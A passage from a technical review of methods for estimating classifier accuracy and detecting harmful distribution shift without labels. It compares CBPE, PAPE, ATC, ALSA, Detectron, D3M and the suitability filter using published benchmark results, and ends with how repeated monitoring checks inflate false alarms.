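Estimating weights for broad groups of inputs, instead of for every combination of features, can reduce this noise. Leest and colleagues mention methods that use only the groups relevant to the classifier's errors. Importance weighting also assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed, so it can give misleading accuracy estimates when a pipeline fault corrupts the recorded inputs.

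### Estimating the confusion matrix

Accuracy can hide failures on a rare class. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a fraud classifier that labels every payment legitimate is 99% accurate. Operators therefore often track precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. Both come from the confusion matrix, a table that counts predictions by predicted and true class.

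Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which NannyML's software includes, estimates the expected counts in this table from calibrated probabilities. Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that a payment is fraudulent. If the classifier predicts fraud, the payment adds $p$ to the true positives and $1-p$ to the false positives. If the classifier predicts that the payment is genuine, the payment adds $p$ to the false negatives and $1-p$ to the true negatives.

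Suppose a batch of 1,000 payments contains 100 fraud predictions with an average $p$ of 0.70 and 900 other predictions with an average $p$ of 0.02.

| | Expected fraud | Expected genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted fraud | 70 | 30 |
| Predicted genuine | 18 | 882 |

The estimates are 70% for precision, $70/88\approx 80\%$ for recall and 95.2% for accuracy. For accuracy alone, CBPE gives the same estimate as AC with calibrated confidences. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves that averaging the confidences within each predicted class gives the right accuracy for that class, as long as they are calibrated within it. According to the paper, a correction fitted on one period's labels may stop working after a shift.

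CBPE can have this problem because it calibrates on the reference set. For the earlier classifier that gives every prediction 91.5% confidence, CBPE would still estimate accuracy at 91.5% after the growth of type B had lowered it to 77.5%.

NannyML's later method, probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), uses importance weights to recalibrate for each production batch:

1. Estimate a weight for every reference example with a second classifier, as in importance weighting.
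2. Fit a calibration curve from the classifier's scores to the true labels, counting each reference example according to its weight.
3. Apply the curve to the scores of the production batch.
4. Calculate the expected accuracy or confusion matrix from the new probabilities, as in CBPE.

In the example, 77.5% of predictions on the reference set are correct after it is weighted to match the production mix, so PAPE lowers the confidence from 91.5% to 77.5%. Apart from chance variation in the batch, the error in PAPE's accuracy estimate is at most the remaining calibration error. Like importance weighting, PAPE works only if the label rule hasn't changed and the reference and production inputs overlap.

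The main comparison of these methods, *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024), comes from NannyML itself, which has a commercial interest in the result. Three of the paper's four authors worked there. The study used US census data from 50 states, with five prediction tasks and five kinds of classifier. The training data came from 2015, the reference data from 2016 and the production data from 2017 and 2018. After exclusions, the test covered 959 classifiers and 36,675 batches of 2,000 people.

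Each error is divided by the standard error, the typical chance variation in a batch's result. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. F1, in the last column, combines precision and recall into a single score.

| Method | Average error for accuracy | Average error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| DoC | 1.13 | 2.56 |
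| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Even an estimator that knew the true underlying accuracy would score about 0.8, because the accuracy of each batch varies by chance. PAPE came close to that limit, but its margins over CBPE and importance weighting were small, and ATC hardly improved on assuming no change. The shifts were also mild, so assuming no change would have been off by only about 1.4 points for a classifier with 80% accuracy. Each classifier was tested on data from its own state, two or three years later. The results are therefore weak evidence about larger shifts such as Cao's move from California to South Dakota, where the label rule probably changed as well.

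Batch size also affects the choice of method. Białek and colleagues varied it from 100 to 5,000 for one classifier in California and estimated how well the classifier's scores ranked positives above negatives. All the estimates were less accurate on small batches, and those from importance weighting worsened most.

### Tests on larger shifts

*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) reported larger errors on chest X-rays. The researchers, at the University of Bern and its hospital, declared no competing interests, but they proposed two of the methods they tested. They trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three public X-ray collections. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 points on new images from the same collection, and by about five points on images from the other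 two.

CBPE did well for some measures but failed badly for precision and F1. The study used the classifiers' original confidences, which were poorly calibrated, because preliminary tests of temperature scaling had shown no clear benefit. The failure therefore reflects the poor calibration more than CBPE's formula. The best results overall came from one of the study's own methods, a version of ATC with separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions.

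They also created two artificial shifts. In the first, they added white bars to X-rays so that, in 80% of the training images, the bars were present if the patient had the disease and absent if not. The classifier learned to rely on the bars. When fewer test images followed this pattern, accuracy fell, and the estimates fell too, but not far enough. When more test images followed it, the estimates were too low.

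In the second, they varied the share of patients with the disease from 5% to 95%, compared with 38% in the original data. All the methods performed poorly, because a new class mix changes how often predictions at a given confidence are correct.

Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, try to get more information from the classifier's output. A neural network first calculates a raw score, or logit, for each class, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The probabilities stay the same if every logit rises by the same amount, so this step loses information. ALSA places a set of points, called anchors, among the logits of the reference predictions. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby prediction is correct:

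$$P(\text{correct}\mid z)=\sigma\!\left(\sum_j p_j\,e^{-v_j^2\,\mathrm{dist}(z,a_j)^2}\right).$$

Here $z$ is the list of logits for one prediction, $a_j$ is the anchor's position, $p_j$ is the strength and direction of its effect, $v_j$ sets how quickly the effect fades, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. ALSA fits these values using reference predictions labeled as correct or incorrect, then averages the probabilities over the production batch. A prediction far from every anchor gets probability $1/c$, the same as a random guess among $c$ classes.

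ALSA's distance measure keeps some information about the logits that confidence loses, but it compares only their direction and ignores their overall size. It therefore treats the logits (2, 1) and (20, 10) as identical, although their softmax confidences are 73% and more than 99.9%.

The table shows the average error in percentage points on some of the datasets Liu and colleagues tested. Their version of importance weighting groups inputs by confidence.

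| Dataset | AC | DoC | Importance weighting | ATC | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photos) | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photos) | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100C (corrupted photos) | 9.5 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Amazon reviews (different subpopulation) | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| MNIST-M (altered images of digits) | 13.3 | 13.4 | 16.3 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
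| Office-31 (images from a different source) | 38.7 | 34.5 | 32.9 | 41.6 | 7.8 |
| ogbn-arxiv (network data from later years) | 9.1 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 1.3 |

ATC had the lowest error on ImageNetV2 and the highest on Office-31, where every older method in the table was off by more than 30 points. ALSA avoided errors that large but was not the best everywhere, and its developers ran the comparison. On the corrupted photos, a method based on optimal transport, which measures how far the outputs have moved, was off by only 2.4 points.

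The averages also hide differences between classifiers. On ogbn-arxiv, AC was off by no more than 3.3 points for three neural networks and by 30.1 points for a fourth. Even for the fourth, AC's estimates correlated with the true accuracies at 0.85. Estimates can therefore rise and fall with accuracy while being far from the true values.

In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores by how closely each followed true accuracy across many image datasets. They measured this with $R^2$, which is 1 if a straight line through the scores predicts accuracy perfectly. Turning a score into an accuracy estimate, however, requires fitting that line to labeled data from several shifts.

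Their main finding is that confidence estimates accuracy better when combined with dispersity, the spread of predictions across classes. Under a shift, a classifier may assign most inputs to a few classes with high confidence. The nuclear norm, a score computed from the table of predicted probabilities, is lower when predictions are less confident or less evenly spread. With ten classes, it is 1 if the predictions are fully confident and evenly spread, 0.32 if they are fully confident but all for one class, and 0.10 if every class always gets the same probability. Average confidence is 1 in the first two cases.

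The nuclear norm had an average $R^2$ of 0.984, compared with 0.891 for ATC and 0.863 for average confidence. Its advantage was largest where confidence predicted accuracy poorly. With a ConvNeXt network on corrupted ImageNet photos, its $R^2$ was 0.967, compared with 0.543 for average confidence and 0.409 for ATC. ATC was slightly better on another set of image corruptions. Deng and colleagues had themselves proposed the nuclear norm in earlier work.

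A spread of predictions indicates good performance only if the true classes are also fairly evenly spread. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. A dataset with 1% fraud is far more unbalanced than that. Average confidence and DoC still tracked accuracy well in the same test.

### Separate corrections for rare classes

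Class imbalance can also distort confidence. According to Li and colleagues, classifiers trained mostly on common classes tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A single correction for all classes can match the overall accuracy while leaving both biases in place. Their tool MOVAL, described in October 2026, fits a separate correction for each predicted class. For ATC, it chooses a threshold for each predicted class so that the share of that class's reference predictions above the threshold equals the share that are correct.

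Tests of the approach used two sets of photos, with ten and 100 classes, in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Each set had 95 kinds of artificial corruption. The tests also included a skin-lesion classifier applied to seven collections from other institutions. Class-specific corrections reduced the average error from 6.64 to 5.81 points overall, and from 4.38 to 3.50 for ATC. With temperature scaling before the thresholds, the error fell from 4.45 to 2.93.

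MOVAL can also average several estimators, which gave an error of 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. This result uses a different combination of estimators for each task and measure, so an operator who has to choose a combination in advance may get a larger error.

Class-specific corrections only partly correct the error caused by label shift. When the test images came only from the two rarest classes, the corrections reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for most uses. One reason is that the share of correct predictions within a predicted class depends on the class mix. In the earlier sepsis example, a correction fitted when 50% of the flagged patients had sepsis would still give 50% after the share rose to 69%.

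Other measures were also harder to estimate than accuracy. The average error for F1 fell from 21.25 to 13.95 points, and the error for precision was still 27. Li and colleagues recommend checking a small labeled sample when a shift may have changed the relation between confidence and correctness.

### When the error is as large as the tolerance

Kivimäki and colleagues require, at minimum, that a useful estimator's average error be smaller than the change in accuracy. ATC often failed to meet this requirement in their straight-line test, where it was off by about six points for most classifiers after accuracy had fallen by three. Monitoring requires more precision than this, because the estimate is used to decide whether the drop exceeds the tolerance.

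Suppose the tolerance is three points and the estimate is off by five points on average, as it was for X-rays from other collections. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, their standard deviation is about 6.3 points. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the estimated drop exceeds three points will then raise one on about 32% of batches with no true drop. To keep false alarms to 5% even when the true drop is exactly three points, the operator must raise the alarm threshold to about 13 points. At that threshold, the monitor would detect a true drop of 10 points only about 30% of the time.

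If the estimates have an average error of one point, the same calculation gives an alarm threshold of about five points, and the monitor would almost never miss a 10-point drop. The estimates were that precise for some classifiers in the tests on census and artificial data, but an operator cannot assume the same precision for a new kind of shift.

Real errors also do not follow a bell curve centered on zero. Lost calibration can bias every batch's estimate in the same direction for as long as the shift lasts. Using larger batches or averaging a month of estimates reduces chance variation but does not remove this bias. Where the classifier becomes more overconfident, as the logistic regression did, the bias hides the drop in accuracy. An estimator with a typical error of five points can still reveal most drops of 20 points, but if the tolerance is three points, it is better used to decide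 when to buy labels.

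## Testing one batch for a harmful drop

A monitor can decide whether to raise an alarm without a good estimate of accuracy. It computes a number called a test statistic from the production batch and checks how often batches from the reference set give a value at least as high. The statistic only has to rise when accuracy falls and stay about the same otherwise.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the operator rejects only if the data would be unlikely under it. The significance level $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. If the null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, a test at a level of 0.05 will raise an alarm on at most 5% of unchanged batches, but the level doesn't limit how many harmful shifts the test misses.

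### Why a test for any change is not enough

The usual null hypothesis is that production inputs have the same distribution as reference inputs. One common test trains a second classifier to tell the two apart, as in importance weighting, and checks whether it does better than guessing. Other tests measure a distance between the two sets of inputs. All of these tests would flag Washington, DC in the census example, even though the income classifier did better there than in California.

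Collecting more data makes this problem worse. Suppose phone payments make up half of a reference set but 55% of new payments, and the fraud classifier is equally accurate on phone payments and all others. This shift is benign, but a test at the 5% level would still flag about 17% of batches of 100 payments and nearly every batch of 10,000. A test for harmful shifts must use a statistic that responds to new inputs only where the classifier may handle them badly.

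### Disagreement between models

Suppose every fraudulent payment in a fraud classifier's training data was large and made at night, and every genuine one was small and made by day. One model could learn to flag large payments and another to flag payments at night, and both would classify every reference payment correctly. If large daytime payments then become common, the two models will disagree on them. One must be wrong, but the training data can't be used to tell which because it contains no such payments.

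A shift from phones to other devices would not cause this disagreement, because neither model uses the device. Testing for disagreement therefore filters out many benign changes. However, disagreement shows only that the deployed classifier could be wrong. If the large payments are in fact the fraudulent ones, the model that relies on size is right every time.

Checking for disagreement between models can also miss errors. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied "check models", which mark a prediction as probably wrong when they disagree with the deployed classifier. A check model learns from the same training data as the classifier, so it usually agrees with the classifier's correct predictions. But it may also make the same mistakes, and then the estimated accuracy is too high.

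One way to estimate accuracy without labels is to train several varied models, assign new labels to the inputs where they disagree with the classifier, and retrain them so that they disagree with it on more of its errors. On wildlife camera photographs, one version of this method cut the error of the accuracy estimate by at least 70% compared with earlier methods.

Rosenfeld and Garg's upper limit on the error, described earlier, uses a second model trained to disagree with the classifier. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced an earlier test, Detectron, based on a similar idea. For each production batch, Detectron fine-tunes copies of the classifier to disagree with the original on the batch while still classifying the training data correctly. If the training data determine how to classify the new inputs, the copies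 cannot disagree much without getting training examples wrong.

A flexible model can learn to disagree on some examples in almost any small batch. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure 100 times on held-out reference batches of the same size, and raises an alarm if disagreement on the production batch is unusually high by comparison. The operator has to keep the training data available and fine-tune models for every batch.

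### D3M: sampling disagreement instead of training for it

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which replaces the fine-tuning with random sampling. Krishnan is an author of both papers. D3M has three stages.

**Training.** The classifier's first layers turn each input $x$ into a list of features. D3M then uses a Bayesian last layer, which gives a bell curve of plausible values for each class's logit, with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, instead of the single value an ordinary last layer would give. Training rewards a good fit to the labels and penalizes curves that differ greatly from a standard bell curve. To classify an input, the system averages the class probabilities over many draws from these curves and predicts the class $\bar y$ with the highest average.

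**Calibration.** The operator draws a batch of $m$ inputs, with replacement, from held-out reference data. For each input $x_i$, D3M samples $K$ sets of logits and turns each into class probabilities. It then picks a class at random according to those probabilities:

$$z_i^{(k)}\sim\mathcal N\bigl(\mu(x_i),\sigma^2(x_i)\bigr),\qquad \hat y_i^{(k)}\sim\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(z_i^{(k)}/\tau\bigr).$$

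The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. The random choice is necessary because only the last layer varies, so the sampled logits alone would mostly give the same predictions as the deployed classifier. For each $k$, D3M measures the share of the batch on which the sampled classes differ from the deployed predictions, and keeps the highest share:

$$\phi=\max_{k\le K}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf 1\{\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i\}.$$

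The experiments used $K=5{,}000$ and repeated the calibration on 1,000 resampled batches to get 1,000 reference values of $\phi$. None of these steps needs labels.

**Monitoring.** D3M computes $\phi$ in the same way for a production batch of the same size. It raises an alarm if the result reaches the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the reference values. With $\alpha=0.10$, this threshold is roughly the 900th smallest of the 1,000 values.

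Suppose every prediction in a batch of 50 has 90% confidence, and $\tau=1$. On average, a sampled set of classes differs from the deployed predictions on five inputs, but the largest difference among 5,000 sets is typically 14. If confidence falls to 84%, the largest difference is typically 18 or 19.

The average disagreement here is one minus the average confidence. This holds in general at $\tau=1$, the temperature used for all but one of the datasets below, because D3M samples each input's class separately. In practice, D3M is therefore closer to a test on average confidence than to Detectron's search for a consistent rival model, and it can miss errors that the classifier makes with high confidence.

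Small batches also produce many ties, because $\phi$ can take only a few values. In the illustration, the 90% quantile is 15 disagreements out of 50. Raising an alarm at 15 or more would flag about 31% of unchanged batches, while raising it only above 15 would flag about 8%. The published rule counts a tie as an alarm, so an operator should measure the false-alarm rate on separate reference data before relying on $\alpha$.

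### How well D3M detects harmful shifts

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues first tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy:

- Heart disease: the classifier learned from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and then received patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California.
- CIFAR-10.1: the classifier learned from a standard set of small photographs and then received newly collected ones of the same kinds of object.
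- Camelyon17: the classifier learned to find cancer in tissue images from three hospitals and then received images from another hospital.

The table gives the share of shifted batches that raised an alarm. For D3M, it also gives the standard deviation over ten runs, each with a newly trained and calibrated classifier. The two-sample classifier is the test described above that checks for any change.

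| Data | Batch size | Two-sample classifier | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.19 |
| | 20 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.25 ± 0.28 |
| | 50 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.69 ± 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.40 ± 0.10 |
| | 20 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.45 ± 0.10 |
| | 50 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.89 ± 0.20 |
| | 20 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.93 ± 0.05 |
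| | 50 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |

The new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 look so much like the old ones that the two-sample classifier almost never detected a difference. Detectron detected the shift in 83% of batches of 50, and D3M in 74%. On the heart disease data, where the patients differ more clearly, the two-sample classifier beat both at a batch size of 50.

D3M's heart disease results vary widely between trained monitors. At a batch size of 50, the detection rate averaged 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.33, which means that some monitors detected nearly every shifted batch and others missed most of them. An operator deploys only one monitor and could get either kind. The average was also lower for batches of 20 than for batches of 10, although more data should help. With batches of 200, the detection rate reached 0.99 or higher on all three datasets. With batches of 100, it was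 0.93 on heart disease and 0.91 on CIFAR-10.1, with standard deviations still around 0.10.

The comparison with Detectron favors D3M in several ways. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues ran D3M at a significance level of 0.10 but took Detectron's results from Ginsberg and colleagues, who used 0.05, so D3M could raise twice as many false alarms. They also chose D3M's settings for each batch size partly by how well those settings detected the shift, which an operator cannot do before a shift has happened. They counted only runs whose false-alarm rate on fresh reference data was below 0.10.

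The table also leaves out a second version of Detectron, which measures how uncertain the fine-tuned models are instead of how often they disagree. Ginsberg and colleagues reported that this version, with batches of 50, had detection rates of 0.92 on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.00 on heart disease. Detectron is therefore probably more sensitive than D3M on those two datasets, and D3M's main advantage is that it takes less computation to use.

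### A benign drift and a harmful shift in hospital data

All three benchmark shifts are harmful, so they cannot show whether D3M ignores benign shifts. To test this, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The classifier predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, using about 900 features, including laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours after admission. These tests used a significance level of 0.05 and batches of 200.

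The first test used a classifier trained on admissions up to the middle of 2017 and applied it to patients from later half-years, up to the end of 2021. The patients changed over that period, but the classifier's performance hardly did, and D3M raised few alarms. According to the project page by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, tests based on distances between input distributions "heavily flag" the same change.

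In the second test, the classifier learned only from patients aged 18 to 52 and then received batches with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell clearly as that share grew, and D3M and the other methods, including the distance-based ones, raised more alarms. This shift was easy to detect, since 0.8% of the younger patients died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the older ones.

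D3M's advantage here is that it raised few alarms during the benign drift. That is encouraging, but it comes from one gradual change in one collection of records. A classifier can also become less confident on unfamiliar patients while still classifying them correctly, and this drift did not test that case.

### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees in Nguyen, Shui and colleagues apply to an idealized D3M that can search through every model of a given type. They assume two classes and covariate shift. Let $f$ be the deployed classifier and $\mathcal H_p$ the set of models whose error on reference data is below a chosen limit. The idealized test compares the highest disagreement with $f$ that any model in $\mathcal H_p$ reaches on each distribution:

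$$\epsilon_p=\max_{h\in\mathcal H_p}P_S(h\neq f),\qquad \epsilon_q=\max_{h\in\mathcal H_p}P_T(h\neq f).$$

If $\epsilon_q$ is larger than $\epsilon_p$, the chance of detection approaches 100% as the training set and the production batch grow. If no model in $\mathcal H_p$ disagrees with $f$ more often in production than on reference data, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ plus a term that shrinks quickly as the training set grows.

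The false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover every benign shift. In the payment example, large daytime payments make the two models disagree more, so an alarm is likely even if the deployed classifier classifies them all correctly. The paper calls such a shift deteriorating because the training data leave the classifier's performance uncertain.

The paper proves that if error rises, some acceptable model disagrees more in production, provided the true label rule is itself one of the models under consideration. Its attempted proof of the converse, that enough extra disagreement implies a rise in error, requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the classifier's reference error and $\kappa$ is an upper limit on how much the shift can change the probability of any event.

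Disagreement between two fixed models is such an event, so it cannot rise by more than $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 10 percentage points, disagreement can rise by at most 10 points, but the proof requires a rise of at least 20. No real shift satisfies this condition, so the theory does not show that a D3M alarm means lower accuracy. D3M's definition of deterioration also includes any rise in error, however small.

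A poorly trained classifier makes detection harder. If its reference error is high, $\mathcal H_p$ contains many inaccurate models that already disagree with it on reference data. Then $\epsilon_p$ may be as high as $\epsilon_q$ even when the shift is harmful, and the chance of an alarm stays near the false-alarm rate even with a larger batch.

### What D3M saves

Once D3M is in use, each check needs only the classifier, the 1,000 reference values and some random draws. The operator doesn't have to fine-tune anything or store training records where the classifier is used, which matters when the records contain patients' data. Detectron needs the training records and fine-tuning for every batch.

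Most of D3M's computation happens before deployment. On computing clusters, training and calibration took less than five minutes for heart disease, less than ten for CIFAR-10 and less than an hour for the two larger datasets. Finding good settings requires repeated runs, and Nguyen, Shui and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on those settings.

The deployed classifier also needs the Bayesian last layer. An operator can add one to an existing neural network by freezing its earlier layers and training a new last layer, as in the Camelyon17 test, but the new layer then makes the predictions. D3M does not yet work for language models that classify text by following instructions in a prompt.

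### The suitability filter

If Detectron or D3M raises no alarm, the classifier may be doing well, or the batch may have been too small to show a problem. A hospital about to use another hospital's classifier needs positive evidence that it will stay accurate there. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this purpose. The test returns SUITABLE if the evidence shows that accuracy is within a chosen margin of its reference value, and INCONCLUSIVE otherwise.

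The filter first estimates the chance that each prediction is correct. It computes 12 signals from the classifier's output, including the highest confidence, the highest logit, the gap between the two highest logits and the spread of the class probabilities. A logistic regression, fitted on labeled data that the classifier did not learn from, combines them into one probability:

$$p_c(x)=\sigma\bigl(w^\top s(x)+b\bigr).$$

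Here $s(x)$ is the list of signals, $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights and constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The filter then averages $p_c$ over a second labeled reference set and over the production batch. These averages, $\hat\mu_S$ and $\hat\mu_T$, estimate accuracy without using labels.

To compare the averages, Pouget and colleagues use a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin $m$. The null hypothesis is that it *is* worse by more than the margin. For the filter, the margin is the tolerance, and the statistic is

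$$t=\frac{\hat\mu_T+m-\hat\mu_S}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T+s_S^2/n_S}},$$

where $s_T$ and $s_S$ are the standard deviations of $p_c$ in the production batch and the reference set, and $n_T$ and $n_S$ are their sizes. At the 5% level, the result is SUITABLE if $t$ exceeds about 1.65, or slightly more for small batches. The result can be INCONCLUSIVE because accuracy seems to have fallen too far or because the batch is too small to tell.

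### Tests of the suitability filter

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite images, microscope images of cells and online comments. They grouped the data by year, region, cell type or the identities mentioned in a comment, and used each group in turn as the production batch. They set the margin to zero and the significance level to 0.05. False reassurance means a SUITABLE result when the classifier was less accurate on the batch than on the reference set.

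| Data | Correct decisions | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, same years as training | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| Satellite images, later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Cell images, same experiments as training | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Cell images, new experiments | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Online comments, by identity mentioned | 93.3% | 0.2% |

The satellite images provided nearly 29,000 comparisons. The filter never returned SUITABLE in the about 8,400 comparisons where accuracy on the batch was more than three points below the reference. It returned SUITABLE at least 80% of the time when accuracy was more than three points above the reference, and always when accuracy was more than six points above.

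The 29,000 comparisons are not independent. They combine 46 groups of images with three trained classifiers and many choices of reference data, and some groups overlap, such as all images from 2016 and European images from 2016. The perfect record on large drops therefore comes from a few dozen related shifts. Every satellite group had at least 666 images, so the results provide little evidence about batches of 50.

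A single signal often did nearly as well as all 12. Decisions based on the highest logit alone were correct 80.2% of the time on images from the same years and 91.9% on later ones. But a badly chosen signal could be dangerous. A filter that used only the standard deviation of the logits missed the drop in 81% of the later-year cases where accuracy had fallen.

### Miscalibration and the margin

The 5% limit on false reassurance holds only if $p_c$ is calibrated on the production batch, or if the operator knows how far off it is. On the satellite images, the filter often overestimated accuracy after a shift, and the overestimate grew as true accuracy fell. But it grew more slowly than accuracy fell, so the estimated accuracy still dropped. With a margin of zero, that drop was usually enough to prevent a wrong SUITABLE result.

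A zero margin is impractical, though, because a batch with the same accuracy as the reference set would pass only about 5% of the time. With a larger margin, overestimating accuracy is more harmful. Suppose the filter's estimate of any drop is only 60% of the true drop, so that an eight-point drop is estimated at 4.8 points. The result would be INCONCLUSIVE with a margin of zero, but SUITABLE with a margin of five points and enough data. In an experiment with a five-point margin, Pouget and colleagues found that miscalibration raised the rate of false reassurance.

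They propose correcting the margin with a small labeled sample from the new setting. If $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_T$ are the amounts by which the filter overestimates accuracy on the reference set and in production, the corrected margin is

$$m'=m+\Delta_S-\Delta_T.$$

In the example, $\Delta_S$ is zero and $\Delta_T$ is 3.2 points, so the margin shrinks from five points to 1.8 and the eight-point drop no longer passes. The main experiments did not use this correction. It needs labels, and if measured during one shift, it may be wrong for the next. Pouget and colleagues limit the filter to covariate shift, and to average accuracy rather than the reliability of individual predictions.

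### Which mistake should the test limit?

Detectron and D3M presume that the classifier is healthy, while the suitability filter presumes that it has deteriorated.

| | Detectron and D3M | Suitability filter |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The batch resembles the reference set | Accuracy has fallen by more than the margin |
| Mistake that $\alpha$ limits | Alarm on an unchanged batch | SUITABLE result after a harmful drop |
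| Result when there is too little data | No alarm | INCONCLUSIVE |

To isolate the effect of the null hypothesis, suppose an operator applies both kinds of test to the same estimates, at a significance level of 0.05. One test raises an alarm if there is clear evidence of any drop. The other is the suitability filter, with its margin set to the operator's tolerance of five points. Average estimated correctness is 90% on a reference set of 10,000 examples and 86% on a production batch, and the individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points in both.

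| Batch size | Estimated drop, with 90% range | Test for any drop | Suitability filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 points (−0.8 to 8.8) | No alarm | INCONCLUSIVE |
| 2,000 | 4 points (3.2 to 4.8) | Alarm | SUITABLE |

With 50 inputs, the data are consistent with anything from no drop to a drop of almost nine points. The test for any drop raises no alarm because zero lies within that range, and the filter is inconclusive because five points does too. An operator who took the lack of an alarm as good news would be relying on the same evidence that was too weak for the filter to certify the batch.

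With 2,000 inputs, both results are correct, because accuracy has probably fallen but by less than the tolerance. If so, the shift is benign and the alarm is false. The operator can avoid such alarms by building the tolerance into the alarm test as well, so that it raises an alarm only when the whole range lies above five points. For example, an estimated drop of eight points in a batch of 200 has a range of about 5.6 to 10.4 and would raise an alarm. The operator can then run both tests with the same tolerance and collect more data if neither is conclusive.

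The choice depends on which mistake is worse. For a new hospital deciding whether to start using a sepsis classifier, it may be worth waiting for a SUITABLE result. For a classifier already in use, treating every INCONCLUSIVE result as an alarm would cause many false alarms. In the example, a batch of 50 with no drop would be INCONCLUSIVE about 47% of the time. The filter needs about 100 inputs to pass such a batch 80% of the time, and about 280 if the tolerance is three points. These error rates apply to a single check, and repeated checks need further corrections.

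Neither choice of null hypothesis helps detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. D3M would raise an alarm no more often than before the shift. The filter would return SUITABLE as often as if accuracy had not dropped, and a larger batch would make that wrong result more likely.

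## Monitoring continuously without piling up false alarms

Suppose a monitor tests a new batch every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 79\%.$$

Over a year, the operator can expect about 18 false alarms from a classifier whose accuracy never changes.

Pooling each day's data with the earlier data before testing does not solve the problem. With a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, ten equally spaced checks of a growing sample give about a 19% chance of a false alarm, and more checks raise it further. A statistician called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954 (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022, *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*).

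The operator can limit false alarms by making each test stricter. To keep the total false-alarm chance at 5% over 30 checks, the operator can run each test at a significance level of 0.17%. If monitoring has no end date, the levels have to keep shrinking so that their sum stays at 5%. Under one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, the 30th check would have a level of about 0.003%. In their simulations, such corrections gave looser bounds than methods designed for repeated checks, so a monitor that uses these corrections needs more data to detect a real drop.

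Many monitors test a sliding window of recent inputs, so each test shares nearly all its data with the one before. If one test raises no alarm, the next probably won't either. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) reports that standard thresholds then produce false alarms orders of magnitude less often than the stated limit allows. The operator does not know the true false-alarm rate, and the monitor misses shifts that a better-calibrated threshold would detect.

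### Three limits on false alarms

Let $T$ be the time of the first alarm when there has been no harmful shift. A guarantee can limit $T$ in three ways.

| Guarantee | Formula | Daily independent test at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever raising a false alarm | $P(T<\infty)\le\delta$ | 100% |
| Chance of a false alarm within a period $w$ | $P(T\le w)\le\delta$ | 79% for 30 days |
| Average time to a false alarm | $\mathbb{E}[T]\ge A$ | 20 days |

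Statisticians call the average time to a false alarm the average run length. If the average is 1,000 days and a false alarm is equally likely every day, there is a 31% chance of one within a year. Monitors with the same average can differ widely in when they raise false alarms. For example, a monitor that raises one on day 1 half of the time, and on day 1,999 otherwise, also averages 1,000 days.

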